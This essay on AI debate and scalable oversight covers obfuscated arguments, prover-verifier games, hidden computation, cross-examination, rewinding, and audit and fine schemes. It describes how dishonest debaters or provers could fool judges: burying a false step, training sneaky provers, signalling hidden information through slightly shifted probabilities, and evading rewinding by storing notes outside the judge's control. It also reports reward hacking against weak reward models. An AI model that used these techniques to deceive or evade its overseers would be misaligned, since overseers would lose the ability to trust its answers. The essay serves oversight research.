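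With this procedure, each of three models solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when they wrote 32 attempts and picked their best. This improvement comes from the whole procedure, including the revisions, and Huang and Yang did not measure the grader by itself. They observed from long use that the grader seldom misses a critical error but sometimes reports gaps that no mathematician would regard as gaps. An optional extra step reviews the grader's report and deletes mistaken complaints. The model that wrote the solution may also disagree with a complaint and rewrite the passage to make it clearer.

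A solution was accepted only if the grader found no errors in any of five runs. Requiring more clean runs catches more errors but also rejects more sound proofs. If each run independently has a 10% chance of raising a baseless complaint, a sound proof passes all five only 59% of the time.

Debate over mathematical answers is likewise better at catching wrong answers than at confirming correct ones. In *VeRA* (2026), a panel of AI agents debated 195 candidate answers to 58 problems, and a single AI judge assessed the same answers for comparison. Debate cut the average number of wrong answers accepted from 24.7 to 3.0 out of 137 (about 2%), but it cut the number of right answers rejected only from 27.7 to 21.0 out of 58 (more than a third). Some of the rejected solutions were hard to check, and in other cases agents raised incorrect objections or the evidence fell short of the threshold for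 acceptance. Debate also used up to 25 model calls per answer against one for the single judge, so part of the improvement comes from extra computation.

The distinction between errors and gaps looks promising for the obfuscation problem, because asking authors to fill their gaps might separate honest arguments from obfuscated ones. If the dishonest debater defends a false claim with coin-flip statements, the grader would find no critical error in "B implies A", only a missing reason. When asked for the reason, the debater splits the step into two more claims of the same kind, so filling one gap opens two. An honest author whose steps rest on things the grader can confirm will eventually fill every gap. But that takes as long as writing out the whole argument, and a grader who stops earlier sees open gaps in both arguments.

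### Writing the whole argument first

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post on obfuscated arguments proposed that each debater start by writing out a full, detailed argument in terms the judge can understand. Each debater reads the other's argument and may quote short passages from it during the debate. If the honest debater quotes a passage and calls it unsupported, the opponent has to answer with the sentences that support it.

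This rule extends quotation matching from a story to the opponent's own argument, where a match proves much more. Two fairly quoted sentences that contradict each other damage a debater's case whatever their context. The rule also gives the honest debater a way to challenge an obfuscated argument. If the text breaks the argument down fully into claims the judge can check, one of them is false, and the honest debater can find it by reading through them. If the text stops at claims the judge can't check, the honest debater can quote any of them and ask for the missing support. A debater who defends a true claim with a complete text can always point to the supporting sentences.

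Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she expected people to run debate in practice, but that it limits debate to questions with an argument short enough to write down. Those questions make up the class MA, in which a checker with limited time, who may make random choices, reads one proof of manageable length. The original proposal was aimed at PSPACE.

At 20 words per leaf, the 1,024-leaf argument takes about 20,000 words, which an AI debater can write and an opponent can read. After ten more rounds of splitting, it takes about 21 million words. Under this rule, an honest debater who cannot write the longer version loses to any opponent who asks for support.

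A milder version lets the judge decline to pick a winner. Radhakrishnan wanted debates to end undecided if neither side presented a complete and convincing case. Michael and colleagues suggested that, in the worst case, judges could decide only when one side had given positive proof. They acknowledged that this gives up much of the power of the original proposal, in which a failure to refute a claim counts as evidence for it. They hoped to move back towards the original as debaters improved and judges learned how much to trust them.

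Debaters still receive scores when a debate ends undecided. Each debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally assigns to its answer. If the judge ends at 95% for the honest side, the honest debater scores about −0.07 and the liar about −4.3. If the judge ends at 50%, both score −1, so a debater with a false answer gains a lot by making the debate impossible to decide. If debaters can choose their answers, a true answer with a short proof scores best, so they have an incentive to be honest on questions that have such an answer. But a true answer that nobody can prove briefly scores about the same as a well-obfuscated false one.

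Requiring positive proof would also exclude judgement learned from many examples. Michael and colleagues suggest testing debate directly on such knowledge or finding another way to extract it.

### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to produce answers that a weaker system can check, without running a debate. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) judges whether they are correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models at OpenAI this way on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The training alternated between two stages:

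1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct, from a mixture that earlier provers had written.
2. The prover, which received one of two roles at random, learned to convince the new verifier. In the helpful role it earned reward for convincing and correct solutions, and in the sneaky role for convincing and incorrect ones.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier the kind of error it would otherwise miss. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. When people judged the solutions under time limits, their accuracy rose over training for the helpful prover's solutions and fell for the sneaky prover's.

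Training a prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. A prover trained only to be correct reached about 80% accuracy on the test problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. A prover trained to be both correct and checkable reached about 60%, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. A developer who required checkable solutions for every answer would lose about a quarter of the correct ones.

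Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to remove the loss by splitting the prover's job between two models. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. They trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form the verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. They also trained a sneaky translator to write convincing proofs of wrong answers.

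| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But the models were small and old (Llama 2 with seven billion parameters as solver and translator), and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee point out that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing the proof. The accuracy figure also counts any right answers whose proofs the verifier would reject, so a judge who accepts only checked answers could still lose accuracy by rejecting correct ones.

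A skilled translator could also make a solver's wrong answer look well supported. Training partly guards against this by taking points from the translator when the solver's answer is wrong and the translation is more convincing than average. This penalty requires known answers during training, which developers will not have for the questions where they most need debate.

Neither method requires the written proof to be the reason the model gave its answer. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility concerns whether a reader can verify a solution, whatever reasoning led to it. This hardly matters in grade-school mathematics, where every right answer has a short proof that a translator can find. But a diagnosis based on a radiologist's experience of reading 50,000 scans may have no such proof, and training a translator to be convincing would push it to invent one.

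Science falls between these cases. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether weaker models could tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning by stronger ones. Some incorrect samples were natural failures, and in others a larger model inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion with as few edits as possible. In mathematics, reasoning that was more useful to weaker models was also easier for them to verify. Graduate-level science was different, because checking it requires facts that readers can't derive from the written steps. A clearly written argument about a chemical reaction can still depend on a measured value, and a judge who doesn't know that value needs a source for it.

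## Penalizing appeals to hidden computation

Debaters often rest a claim on work that the judge never sees, as in "I worked it out, and the answer is 4,812." This is an appeal to *hidden computation*. It comes with no passage to quote, and the full working may be longer than any judge could read. The bluntest response is to count every such appeal as false. What that costs depends on who can repeat the work:

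- Both debaters may be able to rerun the computation, as with a short program whose input everyone knows.
- Only the claimant may be able to run it, because the opponent lacks the computing power or the data.
- There may be nothing to rerun, because the answer came from a trained judgement with no written steps, like the radiologist's.

When both debaters can rerun the computation, the judge can catch a false answer without any special penalty.

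### Halving a disputed computation

The debaters can settle a disputed computation by repeatedly halving it, as they did with the list of 1,024 numbers. Suppose a program takes about a million steps and they disagree about its output. The program's *state* at any moment is the contents of its memory and its place in the instructions, which together are all it needs to continue. In each round the claimant gives the state halfway through the disputed part, and the opponent, who has also run the program, says which half went wrong. After 20 rounds only one step is in dispute, and the judge carries it out.

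An eight-step program shows why a liar can't avoid being caught. Start with 1, and at each step multiply by 3 and keep the last two digits. The true sequence is 3, 9, 27, 81, 43, 29, 87, 61. A liar says that the eighth number is 71. The liar correctly gives 81 for the fourth number, so the opponent disputes the second half. For the sixth number the liar gives 19, which does lead to 71 (19, 57, 71). The opponent's sixth number is 29, so the opponent disputes steps five and six. The liar gives 43 for the fifth number. The judge multiplies 43 by 3, gets 129, and sees that the sixth number should be 29. The liar could have put the false step elsewhere, but any eight-step sequence from 1 to 71 contains one.

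Cryptographers call this arrangement refereed delegation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum studied a client who gives the same computation to several servers, at least one of them honest, and settles disagreements by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same method as a warm-up to their doubly-efficient debate, where some steps may be questions for a human judge. An honest opponent who reruns each disputed stretch does about two million steps in all, because each stretch is half as long as the last. The judge reads 20 states and carries out one step.

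Counting unchecked claims as true is safe here, because the opponent can work out every state and so always knows which half to dispute. A penalty on hidden computation would only add false rejections of honest claimants.

### Writing down every step

Halving gets expensive when the state is large. If the program uses a gigabyte of memory, the judge has to read 20 states of a gigabyte each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main protocol avoids this by having the claimant commit to everything at the start:

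1. The claimant writes out the result of every step.
2. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the few earlier entries it depends on, and rules on that step alone.

The judge never reads the rest of the record. For a computation of T steps, each honest debater does work proportional to T log T, which for a million steps is about 20 million basic operations, up to a constant factor. The factor of 20 comes from keeping track of positions in the record. The number of questions put to a human judge does not depend on T. A liar with unlimited computing power still loses, because a false final answer requires at least one false step, and the honest opponent can find that step by doing the computation once.

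Real tasks include steps on which people would disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exams after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so the claimant states a probability, for example, that three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If the opponent disputes this, the judge puts the question to human raters, and the claimant wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

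"Close enough" has to be strict because small errors can add up over many steps. The proof therefore assumes a limit, K, on how far the computation magnifies them: if every step's probability is off by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer is off by less than K times that amount. The number of ratings grows with K squared but not with T, though it is still too large to be practical. With K equal to 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step and allows a gap of one part in 600. A tighter proof could lower the number of ratings, but measuring a share that precisely would still take hundreds of thousands.

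The result also assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole record, that the debaters can predict what people would say at each step, and that people's answers are right on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the second assumption may overestimate the debaters. If raters reliably misjudge one kind of step, a dishonest debater can build an argument on steps of that kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conference slides list biased human judgement and obfuscated arguments as future work.

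### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's reading in bits. It treats the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value it says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, its claimed value and the values of its two inputs. Naming one gate out of a million takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total.

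They also proved a lower limit on how many bits the judge must read. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, could only ever reach about a million different positions in the input. So 20 bits can't be enough if the answer depends on every bit of an input longer than that. Letting the judge choose at random lowers the limit by at most three bits.

They conclude from this that a million-bit input needs only around 20 bits of reading, however hard the problem. That figure is a lower limit, and the method doesn't reach it on every problem. If the circuit has a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits. This is still very little, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a function that everyone in the debate knows. It is an open problem whether the count stays this low for debaters with limited computing power, or for a judge that is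 itself an opaque language model. The steps in this model are logic gates, so the count doesn't include any questions put to a person.

### When the opponent can't find the bad step

Before Barnes and Christiano wrote about obfuscated arguments, Barnes and colleagues' report on their 2019 work called the same difficulty the *long computation problem*. A dishonest debater who cites a computation too long for either side to follow gets at least a draw. Besides the two pipes and the counting problem, the report gives an example in which the honest debater knows that something exists but can't produce it.

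Suppose a formula turns every 200-digit number into a 100-digit fingerprint, and two debaters disagree about whether two different numbers ever share a fingerprint. Some must, because there are far more numbers than fingerprints, but if the formula is good, nobody can find a matching pair. The dishonest debater claims to have checked every pair and found no match, then splits the pairs into two groups and says neither contains one. The honest debater knows this is false but can only guess where a matching pair is. After enough splits, the dispute is about a single pair, which almost certainly doesn't match, so the judge checks it and rules for the dishonest debater.

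In this example, the honest debater has a short, sound argument, as Barnes did with the perpetual motion argument against the two pipes. A judge who weighed each side's whole case might well accept it. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on judges doing so, because they expected judges in unfamiliar subjects to be better at judging one small claim than at comparing two large arguments.

A penalty on hidden computation would defeat this liar, because "I went through all the pairs" would count as false. On a problem small enough for a powerful computer to search, it would also defeat a claimant who had actually gone through every case.

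### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues' debate rules include *cross-examination*, which is aimed at debaters who keep their working vague. A debater can ask about something its opponent wrote earlier. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was immediately after writing that text, with no knowledge of anything later. The question and the answer are each limited to 200 characters. The debater can put the same question to, say, ten copies and choose which answer to show the judge. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

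Questioning several copies of a debater makes it hard for the debater to claim a calculation that never took place. The opponent can ask ten copies whether the 500th intermediate result was odd or even. If each copy guesses at random, all ten agree only about once in 512 tries, and the opponent can show the judge any disagreement. If the copies agree because the debater fixed every intermediate result in advance, the opponent can check those results like a written record and look for the false step.

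Cross-examination also catches shifts in meaning. In the debate about the melting ice cube, the dishonest side argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The honest side could ask an early copy whether "the iceberg" included the air. If it excluded the air, a rise in the ice's displacement need not mean a rise in the total. If it included the air, the iceberg as a whole doesn't sink, because part of it has escaped. Either answer invalidates a step in the argument, and the judge can see a refusal to answer, which is evidence of evasion.

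Cross-examination does not solve the long computation problem. A liar who has worked out a long, consistent but flawed argument will give the same answers every time. The opponent knows what the liar claims at every step but still can't tell which step is false.

The rule can also hurt honest debaters. Suppose an honest debater makes a mistake in one answer out of 20. An opponent who asks ten copies the same question has about a 40% chance of getting at least one mistaken answer to show the judge. A judge who punishes any inconsistency would often punish this debater, so the judge needs to see how often the copies disagreed as well as the worst example.

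Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never settle. The two debaters are copies of one model, so each wants its own copies to agree with one another while remaining unpredictable to the other side. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, where teammates must all make the same move, and they suspected that such a game has no stable solution.

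A claimant whose answers look honest can still use them to pass on unrelated information, even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the claimant states probabilities, which need only be accurate to within a tolerance. The claimant can shift its probabilities slightly up if some unrelated hypothesis is true and slightly down if it is false, and still win. Each round reveals very little about the hypothesis, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's partial remedy is to check runs of consecutive rounds for a persistent shift in one direction, which adds to the judge's work and blocks only this kind of signalling. The analysis concerns a mathematical model, so how much real debaters could convey this way is unknown.

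### Computations only the claimant can run

Suppose the claimant ran a simulation of 10^15 steps and the opponent can run only about 10^12. Halving the disputed computation ten times would make it short enough for the opponent to check, but the opponent has to guess which half to pursue each time, as in the counting problem, and so finds a single wrong step about once in 1,024 tries. Counting the claimant's result as true would therefore let nearly every false result through.

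If 80 out of 100 results from hidden computation are correct, a judge who counts them all as false loses 80 true answers to keep out 20 false ones. People could not have got those true answers any other way, and a developer who wanted only answers that weaker systems could reproduce would have little use for a stronger system.

Some of these results need no special treatment because they are hard to find but easy to check. A claimant may need a week of computing to find a school timetable with no clashes, but the opponent can check it for clashes in seconds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocols cover this case. The claimant states the solution and the debate concerns only the computation that checks it, so the opponent never has to repeat the search.

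For other results, the claimant can prove to the judge that it ran the computation correctly. In an *interactive proof*, a judge asks a single powerful system, the prover, randomly chosen questions, and a prover with a false result is very likely to fail at least one. There is no opponent, so the method doesn't require assuming that one of two debaters is honest. Blockchains already use related proofs. However, these proofs are designed for programs that can be written out in full, and many tasks that developers want to oversee also depend on outside sources, such as human judgement or the web.

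Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, extended interactive proofs to some of these tasks. Nobody can do it for all of them. If the final answer depends on every single human judgement being right, a judge has no choice but to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the answers it consulted were wrong. They suggest creating robustness by asking several people each question and taking the majority. Their most economical protocol for robust computations works as follows:

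1. The prover runs the computation, records every question it asked and every answer it received, and sends the judge a short code computed from the whole record. Changing the record afterwards without changing the code is computationally infeasible.
2. The prover gives a short proof that the computation, with those recorded answers, produces the claimed result.
3. The judge picks entries of the record at random, has the prover reveal them, and checks those answers against the human judges or the database.

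If the result is false, more than the tolerated share of the recorded answers must be wrong, so random checks have a good chance of finding one. How many checks the judge needs depends on how much error the result can absorb. These figures follow from the arithmetic of random sampling:

| Share of wrong answers that the result tolerates | Checks needed to cut the chance of missing a false result to one in a thousand |
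|---|---|
| 30% | 20 |
| 10% | 66 |
| 1% | 688 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 |

A contract review that used 100,000 human judgements and could tolerate errors in 1% of them would need fewer than 700 checks. The dishonest argument with one false leaf among 1,024 does not allow this reduction, because a single error overturns its conclusion. The robustness condition is related to the stability that Li and colleagues require of a whole argument.

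Chen and colleagues also treat computations that are not robust but consult a source that is a low-degree polynomial. One check at a random point is then enough, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. Any database can be rewritten as such a polynomial, but the judge needs the polynomial's value at a point that is usually not one of the original entries, so someone trustworthy has to compute it. No one knows of a way to write human judgement in this form.

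*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the method more efficient by relying on the prover being a model that runs on a machine the judge controls. The judge saves the model's state, asks for one entry of its record, then restores the saved state and asks for another. The model has no memory of the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. This is close to cross-examination, except that the judge asks the questions. Rewinding replaces the code that locked the record, so the protocol needs no cryptography and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The computation must still be robust, and the judge has to process a description of it once in advance.

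Guan and colleagues tested this with the kind of digit classifier that Irving and colleagues used as a judge. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of pixels from one image and checked whether most of its answers favoured a given digit. At the largest size, the computation called the classifier 67 million times, while the judge called it about 76 times and had about a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. The judge used about an eighth of the computing time needed to run the computation, and the prover did roughly 60 times the work of running it.

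So few checks were enough because the votes were lopsided. The 76 checks imply that about 30% of the classifier's answers could have changed without changing the majority. A computation that could tolerate changes to only 1% of its answers would need about 2,800 checks for the same certainty.

The guarantee from rewinding no longer holds if the model can store information somewhere the judge does not rewind. For example, the model could keep track of earlier questions by writing notes to a file or sending a message to another system. So an AI agent could not have internet access during the test.

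Both proof methods also require the judge to know the program and its input, and they establish that the program gives the claimed result on that input. If the simulation uses a poor model of the weather, a valid proof shows only that the claimant ran that model correctly. A debate opponent could still attack the choice of model, possibly without repeating the simulation.

### Judgements with no steps

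Nobody can split a judgement in half or prove it if it has no steps. The debaters in Barnes and colleagues' project had this problem with a physics question about a slinky. Videos showed what the slinky did, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a convincing explanation. The team dropped the question because they did not require debate to work when a debater's case amounts to "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence." That was a reasonable choice for research on debate, but a scoring rule based on it would penalize a correct answer that anyone could confirm by watching a video.

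Even a neural network's intuitive judgment comes from a computation, with perhaps billions of multiplications. A claimant could in principle prove that its network produced a particular verdict, but this would not show the judge that the verdict was right. The digit experiment has the same limit. The protocol certifies only the classifier's output, which is often wrong when the classifier is given a random set of pixels.

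Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can handle powerful systems whose computations leave no record that people could check. Until someone answers that question, the judge has to rely on track records, as with the radiologist. A flat penalty would ignore track records and treat a system that was right on 95 of 100 past scans like one that guesses. But a track record can mislead, since a dishonest system could answer accurately whenever it expects someone to learn the outcome.

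Because the debaters are usually copies of one model, the judge could also show the scan to fresh copies that have not been assigned a side. If nine out of ten see a tumour, a debater who reports a strong impression of a healthy lung is probably not reporting what the model believes. This would expose a debater who misreports the model's judgement, but it would not detect errors in that judgement.

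## Charging for assertions that may not hold up

Deducting some points for unchecked claims is less drastic than counting them all as false. A penalized claim stays in the debate and can still help the debater who made it win. The effect depends on what triggers the penalty, because debaters learn to do less of whatever loses them points.

### Paying to continue

The best-known scoring penalty in AI debate is the *recursion payment*, which Barnes and Christiano introduced to stop a trick called looping. In their format, each round ends with one of the disputed claims becoming the next question. If a coin flip decides who chooses the claim, a liar who wins the flip can return the debate to an earlier question. If the honest debater needs ten choices in a row to reach something the judge can check, and the liar returns to the original question at every opportunity, getting there takes 2,046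 flips on average.

Under the payment rule, both debaters state at the end of each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next:

- If neither will pay, the debate ends.
- If one will pay, that debater chooses.
- If both will pay, the rules pick one of them at random to choose.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point more than a draw and each choice carries a penalty of 0.01 points. An honest debater with a ten-step argument loses at most 0.1 points to gain that extra point. A liar with only a circular argument can continue forever without reaching a claim that the judge can confirm. The honest debater can state a different answer and make no further choices, so that only the liar is penalized. After 100 rounds, the liar's penalties equal the extra point for winning. If the liar stops earlier, the judge has two unsupported answers and no reason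 to trust either.

The rule works less well when the honest debater wants to continue and the liar wants to block. If both offer to give up points every round, each loses about 10 points over the 2,046 rounds, so the outcome depends on who stops first. If the loop is short enough to fit in the transcript, the judge can see the repeated question and rule against the debater who keeps asking it.

Recursion payments deduct points for continuing a debate but not for making a claim. In the 1,024-leaf argument, getting from the conclusion to a leaf takes ten choices, so the debater defending the argument loses 0.1 points whether the conclusion is true or false. If the judge trusts unchecked claims, the opponent loses the 0.1 points instead. An honest opponent would then do better not to continue the debate, because the chance of reaching the false leaf is only 1 in 1,024.

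### Paying for overconfidence

Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring to penalize overconfident claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who simply picks the better answer will prefer the dishonest debater's 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored the stated probabilities with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a debater expects the most points by stating its real belief. With logarithmic scoring in base 2, the dishonest debater scores 0.03 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and 7.6 fewer when it is false, so it averages about 0.12 points fewer per claim.

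This charge requires someone to find out whether the claim was true. Applying it also takes care when claims depend on one another. In the logic example, "A" and "A implies F" each have about an even chance of being true, but they can't both be true when F is false. An honest opponent who gives each 50% can't convey that. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters answer each question assuming that its author's earlier answers were right. The opponent can then give "A" 50% and, assuming A, give "A implies F" 0%. This exposes the contradiction, but the judge now has to take A for granted, and the liar can collect more convenient assumptions in later rounds.

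### A refutation that costs more than it earns

In a zero-sum debate, a losing debater has no reason to stop arguing. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes scoring that would give that debater a reason to concede. The essay tries to justify debate without assuming that every question splits into steps a person can judge. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns either objecting to the previous statement or conceding. The debate can stop at random after any turn. After each objection, the judge decides whether it would be decisive if it went unanswered. If so, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2, and points add up over the debate.

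In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The second concedes. Each debater gains 1 point and loses 2, so both finish with −1. The AI that proposed doughnuts would have scored higher by conceding at the start.

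The loss for a refuted objection has to be larger than the gain for making it, because a debate may end before anyone answers a false objection. Suppose this happens 10% of the time and the opponent refutes the objection the other 90%. If the debater gains 1 point for objecting and loses 1 when refuted, a false objection earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average. If the debater loses 2 points instead, it earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Even with the 2-point loss, a false objection gains points on average whenever the chance of refutation is below one half.

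Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that the same scoring can let a lie go unchallenged. Suppose the debater who speaks first makes a false proposal. The other debater gains 1 point by refuting it honestly, but then loses 2 if the first gives a false but convincing reply. If such a reply is more likely than not, the other debater should concede. Demski agreed that this was "really bad", since the scheme would work only if the chance of a convincing false reply were below 50% in every case.

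Shah also argued that no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome if every argument, true or false, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge, because nothing in the game then distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones. If honest arguments eventually reach a statement that nobody can convincingly rebut, ordinary zero-sum scoring already rewards honesty, because the honest debater gets the last word. Demski later conceded in a note on the essay that it gives little reason to prefer the new scoring. He still hoped that honest rebuttals would be easier to find during training than dishonest ones, which would need to be tested.

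His proposal still has a practical advantage because, when both debaters are free to agree, developers could penalize any lie they detect by other means, such as inspecting the model's internal workings. In a zero-sum debate with different answers, one side has to defend the worse one, so developers can't punish lying without punishing a debater for playing its assigned role.

Shared losses also have a drawback, which Kovařík described in an argument quoted by Demski. In the example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but keep quiet if it makes both debaters lose. Penalizing both sides whenever the judge can't settle a question would therefore suppress the objections that are hardest to check.

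Demski's scoring charges for being refuted, so an obfuscated argument costs its author nothing if the opponent can't show the judge where it fails.

### Random audits with a fine

A judge can penalize unsupported claims by auditing a random sample and deducting points when debaters can't support the claims they made. Suppose a claim earns 1 point, the judge audits 5% of claims, and the penalty is 20 points. A liar who never has support expects to lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 point per claim, which cancels the gain. An honest debater who fails to support a true claim in 30% of audits expects to lose 0.3 points per claim.

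| Debater | Share of audits failed | Expected fine per claim | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 100% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Honest, a few hard claims | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Honest, more hard claims | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Honest, only unsupportable claims | 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the radiologist who can't explain the diagnosis. That debater gets the same result as the liar, because the audit checks for support and neither has any.

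The threat also has to be credible. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), an economic theory paper, proves that audits can make truthful reports strictly best, but only if the regulator commits to an audit rate in advance, can collect the fines and has a reliable way to verify reports. Without the commitment, a regulator who expects everyone to be truthful has no reason to pay for checks, so the threat is no longer credible. Developers can commit more easily than tax authorities because a program can randomly select what to audit at the promised rate.

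In theory, rare large penalties deter as well as frequent small ones if the expected penalty is the same. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this in training, though without debate. They trained a small language model on scores from a low-compute reward model, a program that rates answers. In an audit, a stronger pair of reward models scored the answer instead, and the language model was penalized if the original score had been too high by more than a set tolerance. Three versions had the same nominal expected penalty of 1 (audit rate times penalty): 2% audits with a penalty of 50, 5% with 20, and 20% with 5.

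The frequent, mild audits worked best. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of the untrained version 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with the rare, severe ones and 71.4% at the 20% rate. One likely reason is that training does not respond only to the expected fine. A few enormous fines dominated the updates and made the training signal erratic. Frequent audits also put more accurate scores into training, but accurate scores without fines, at the 5% rate, reached only 68.0%. The models had one to two billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to large systems. If the pattern does carry over, a developer should prefer a 20% audit rate with a fine of 5 to the 5% rate in the table above, though it requires four times as many audits.

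### When a fine separates honest from dishonest debaters

The table is a special case of a general condition. Let g be the gain from a claim, a the audit rate, F the fine, f a debater's chance of failing an audit, and c the cost of preparing support. A debater expects to earn g − aFf − c by making the claim and nothing by staying silent. To keep liars out and honest debaters in, the charge has to satisfy

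aF·f(honest) + c(honest) < g ≤ aF·f(liar) + c(liar).

Supporting a claim has to be easier for the honest debater than for the dishonest one, counting both the work involved and the risk of failing. If it is equally hard for both, no penalty or audit rate will help. Similarly, employers can infer something about ability from a university degree only if able students find it easier to earn.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models an AI agent that can submit either honest or misleading support for a plan. Misleading support earns V if it gets through and loses L if an audit exposes it, which happens with probability p. Honest support earns nothing extra. The agent has no incentive to mislead when p(V + L) is at least V plus the extra effort that honest support takes. (The paper swaps the signs of the two effort terms, but its payoffs give this version.) With V = 1 and p = 5%, L has to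 be at least 19 when both kinds of support take the same effort, and at least 23 when honest support takes 0.2 points more. The second case is the usual one, because fabricating support often takes less effort than gathering evidence.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the incentive to behave well when both the AI system and its auditor are unreliable. The incentive is proportional to the audit rate, to the difference in reward between a good verdict and a bad one, and to the gap between the auditor's true and false positive rates. If those two rates are equal, a fine of any size has no effect on behaviour.

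In the 1,024-leaf argument, the liar fails audits only slightly more often than the honest debater. Suppose an audit checks 20 random leaves, and any faulty one triggers the fine. The liar fails 2% of audits, so with a 5% audit rate, a fine of 20 takes only 0.02 points from the liar on average. A fine of 1,024 would cancel the liar's one-point gain, and an infallible judge could safely impose it. But if the judge wrongly faults 1% of sound leaves, the honest debater fails 18% of audits and the liar 20%. A fine of about 100 then cancels the liar's gain, but it also takes an average of 0.92 points from the honest debater. If the audit instead demands support for all 1,024 leaves, both debaters fail almost every time.

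### Letting debaters report how well they can do

A penalty can also depend on what the debater says about its chances. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study a home exam in which students report their own scores, from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest some of them in class. They want truthful reporting to be every student's best choice whatever the others do, without ever punishing a truthful student, and there is a limit on how harsh the lowest grade can be.

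When a retest always reveals the true score, their solution has one cutoff and one penalty:

1. A student who reports a score at or below the cutoff gets the cutoff as a grade, with no retest.
2. A student who reports a score t above the cutoff faces a retest with probability (t − cutoff) / (t + penalty).
3. If there is no retest, or the retest confirms the report, the grade is t. Otherwise the grade is minus the penalty.

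With a cutoff of 0.6 and a penalty of 0, the worst grade is zero. A student who reports 0.8 is retested 25% of the time, so a false report of 0.8 earns an average grade of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A student who falsely reports 1.0 is retested 40% of the time and also averages 0.6. Every lie above the cutoff earns, on average, what the student could have had by reporting a low score. Raising the penalty to 1 cuts the retest rate for a report of 0.8 from 25% to 11%, and a lie still averages 0.6.

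The drawback is that weak students get higher grades than they deserve. Meir and colleagues proved that no other method meeting their requirements can reduce both the retesting and this excess. With the actual distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, retesting 20% of students keeps the average excess below 5% of the maximum grade, even without negative grades.

In a debate, the "score" could be the debater's chance of supporting a claim on demand. An honest debater that can't support a true claim would report a low number and collect the small guaranteed payment without risking a fine. This improves on a flat fine, but a liar with an unsupported claim could make the same report and collect the same payment, so the judge learns which claims have support but not which unsupported claims are true.

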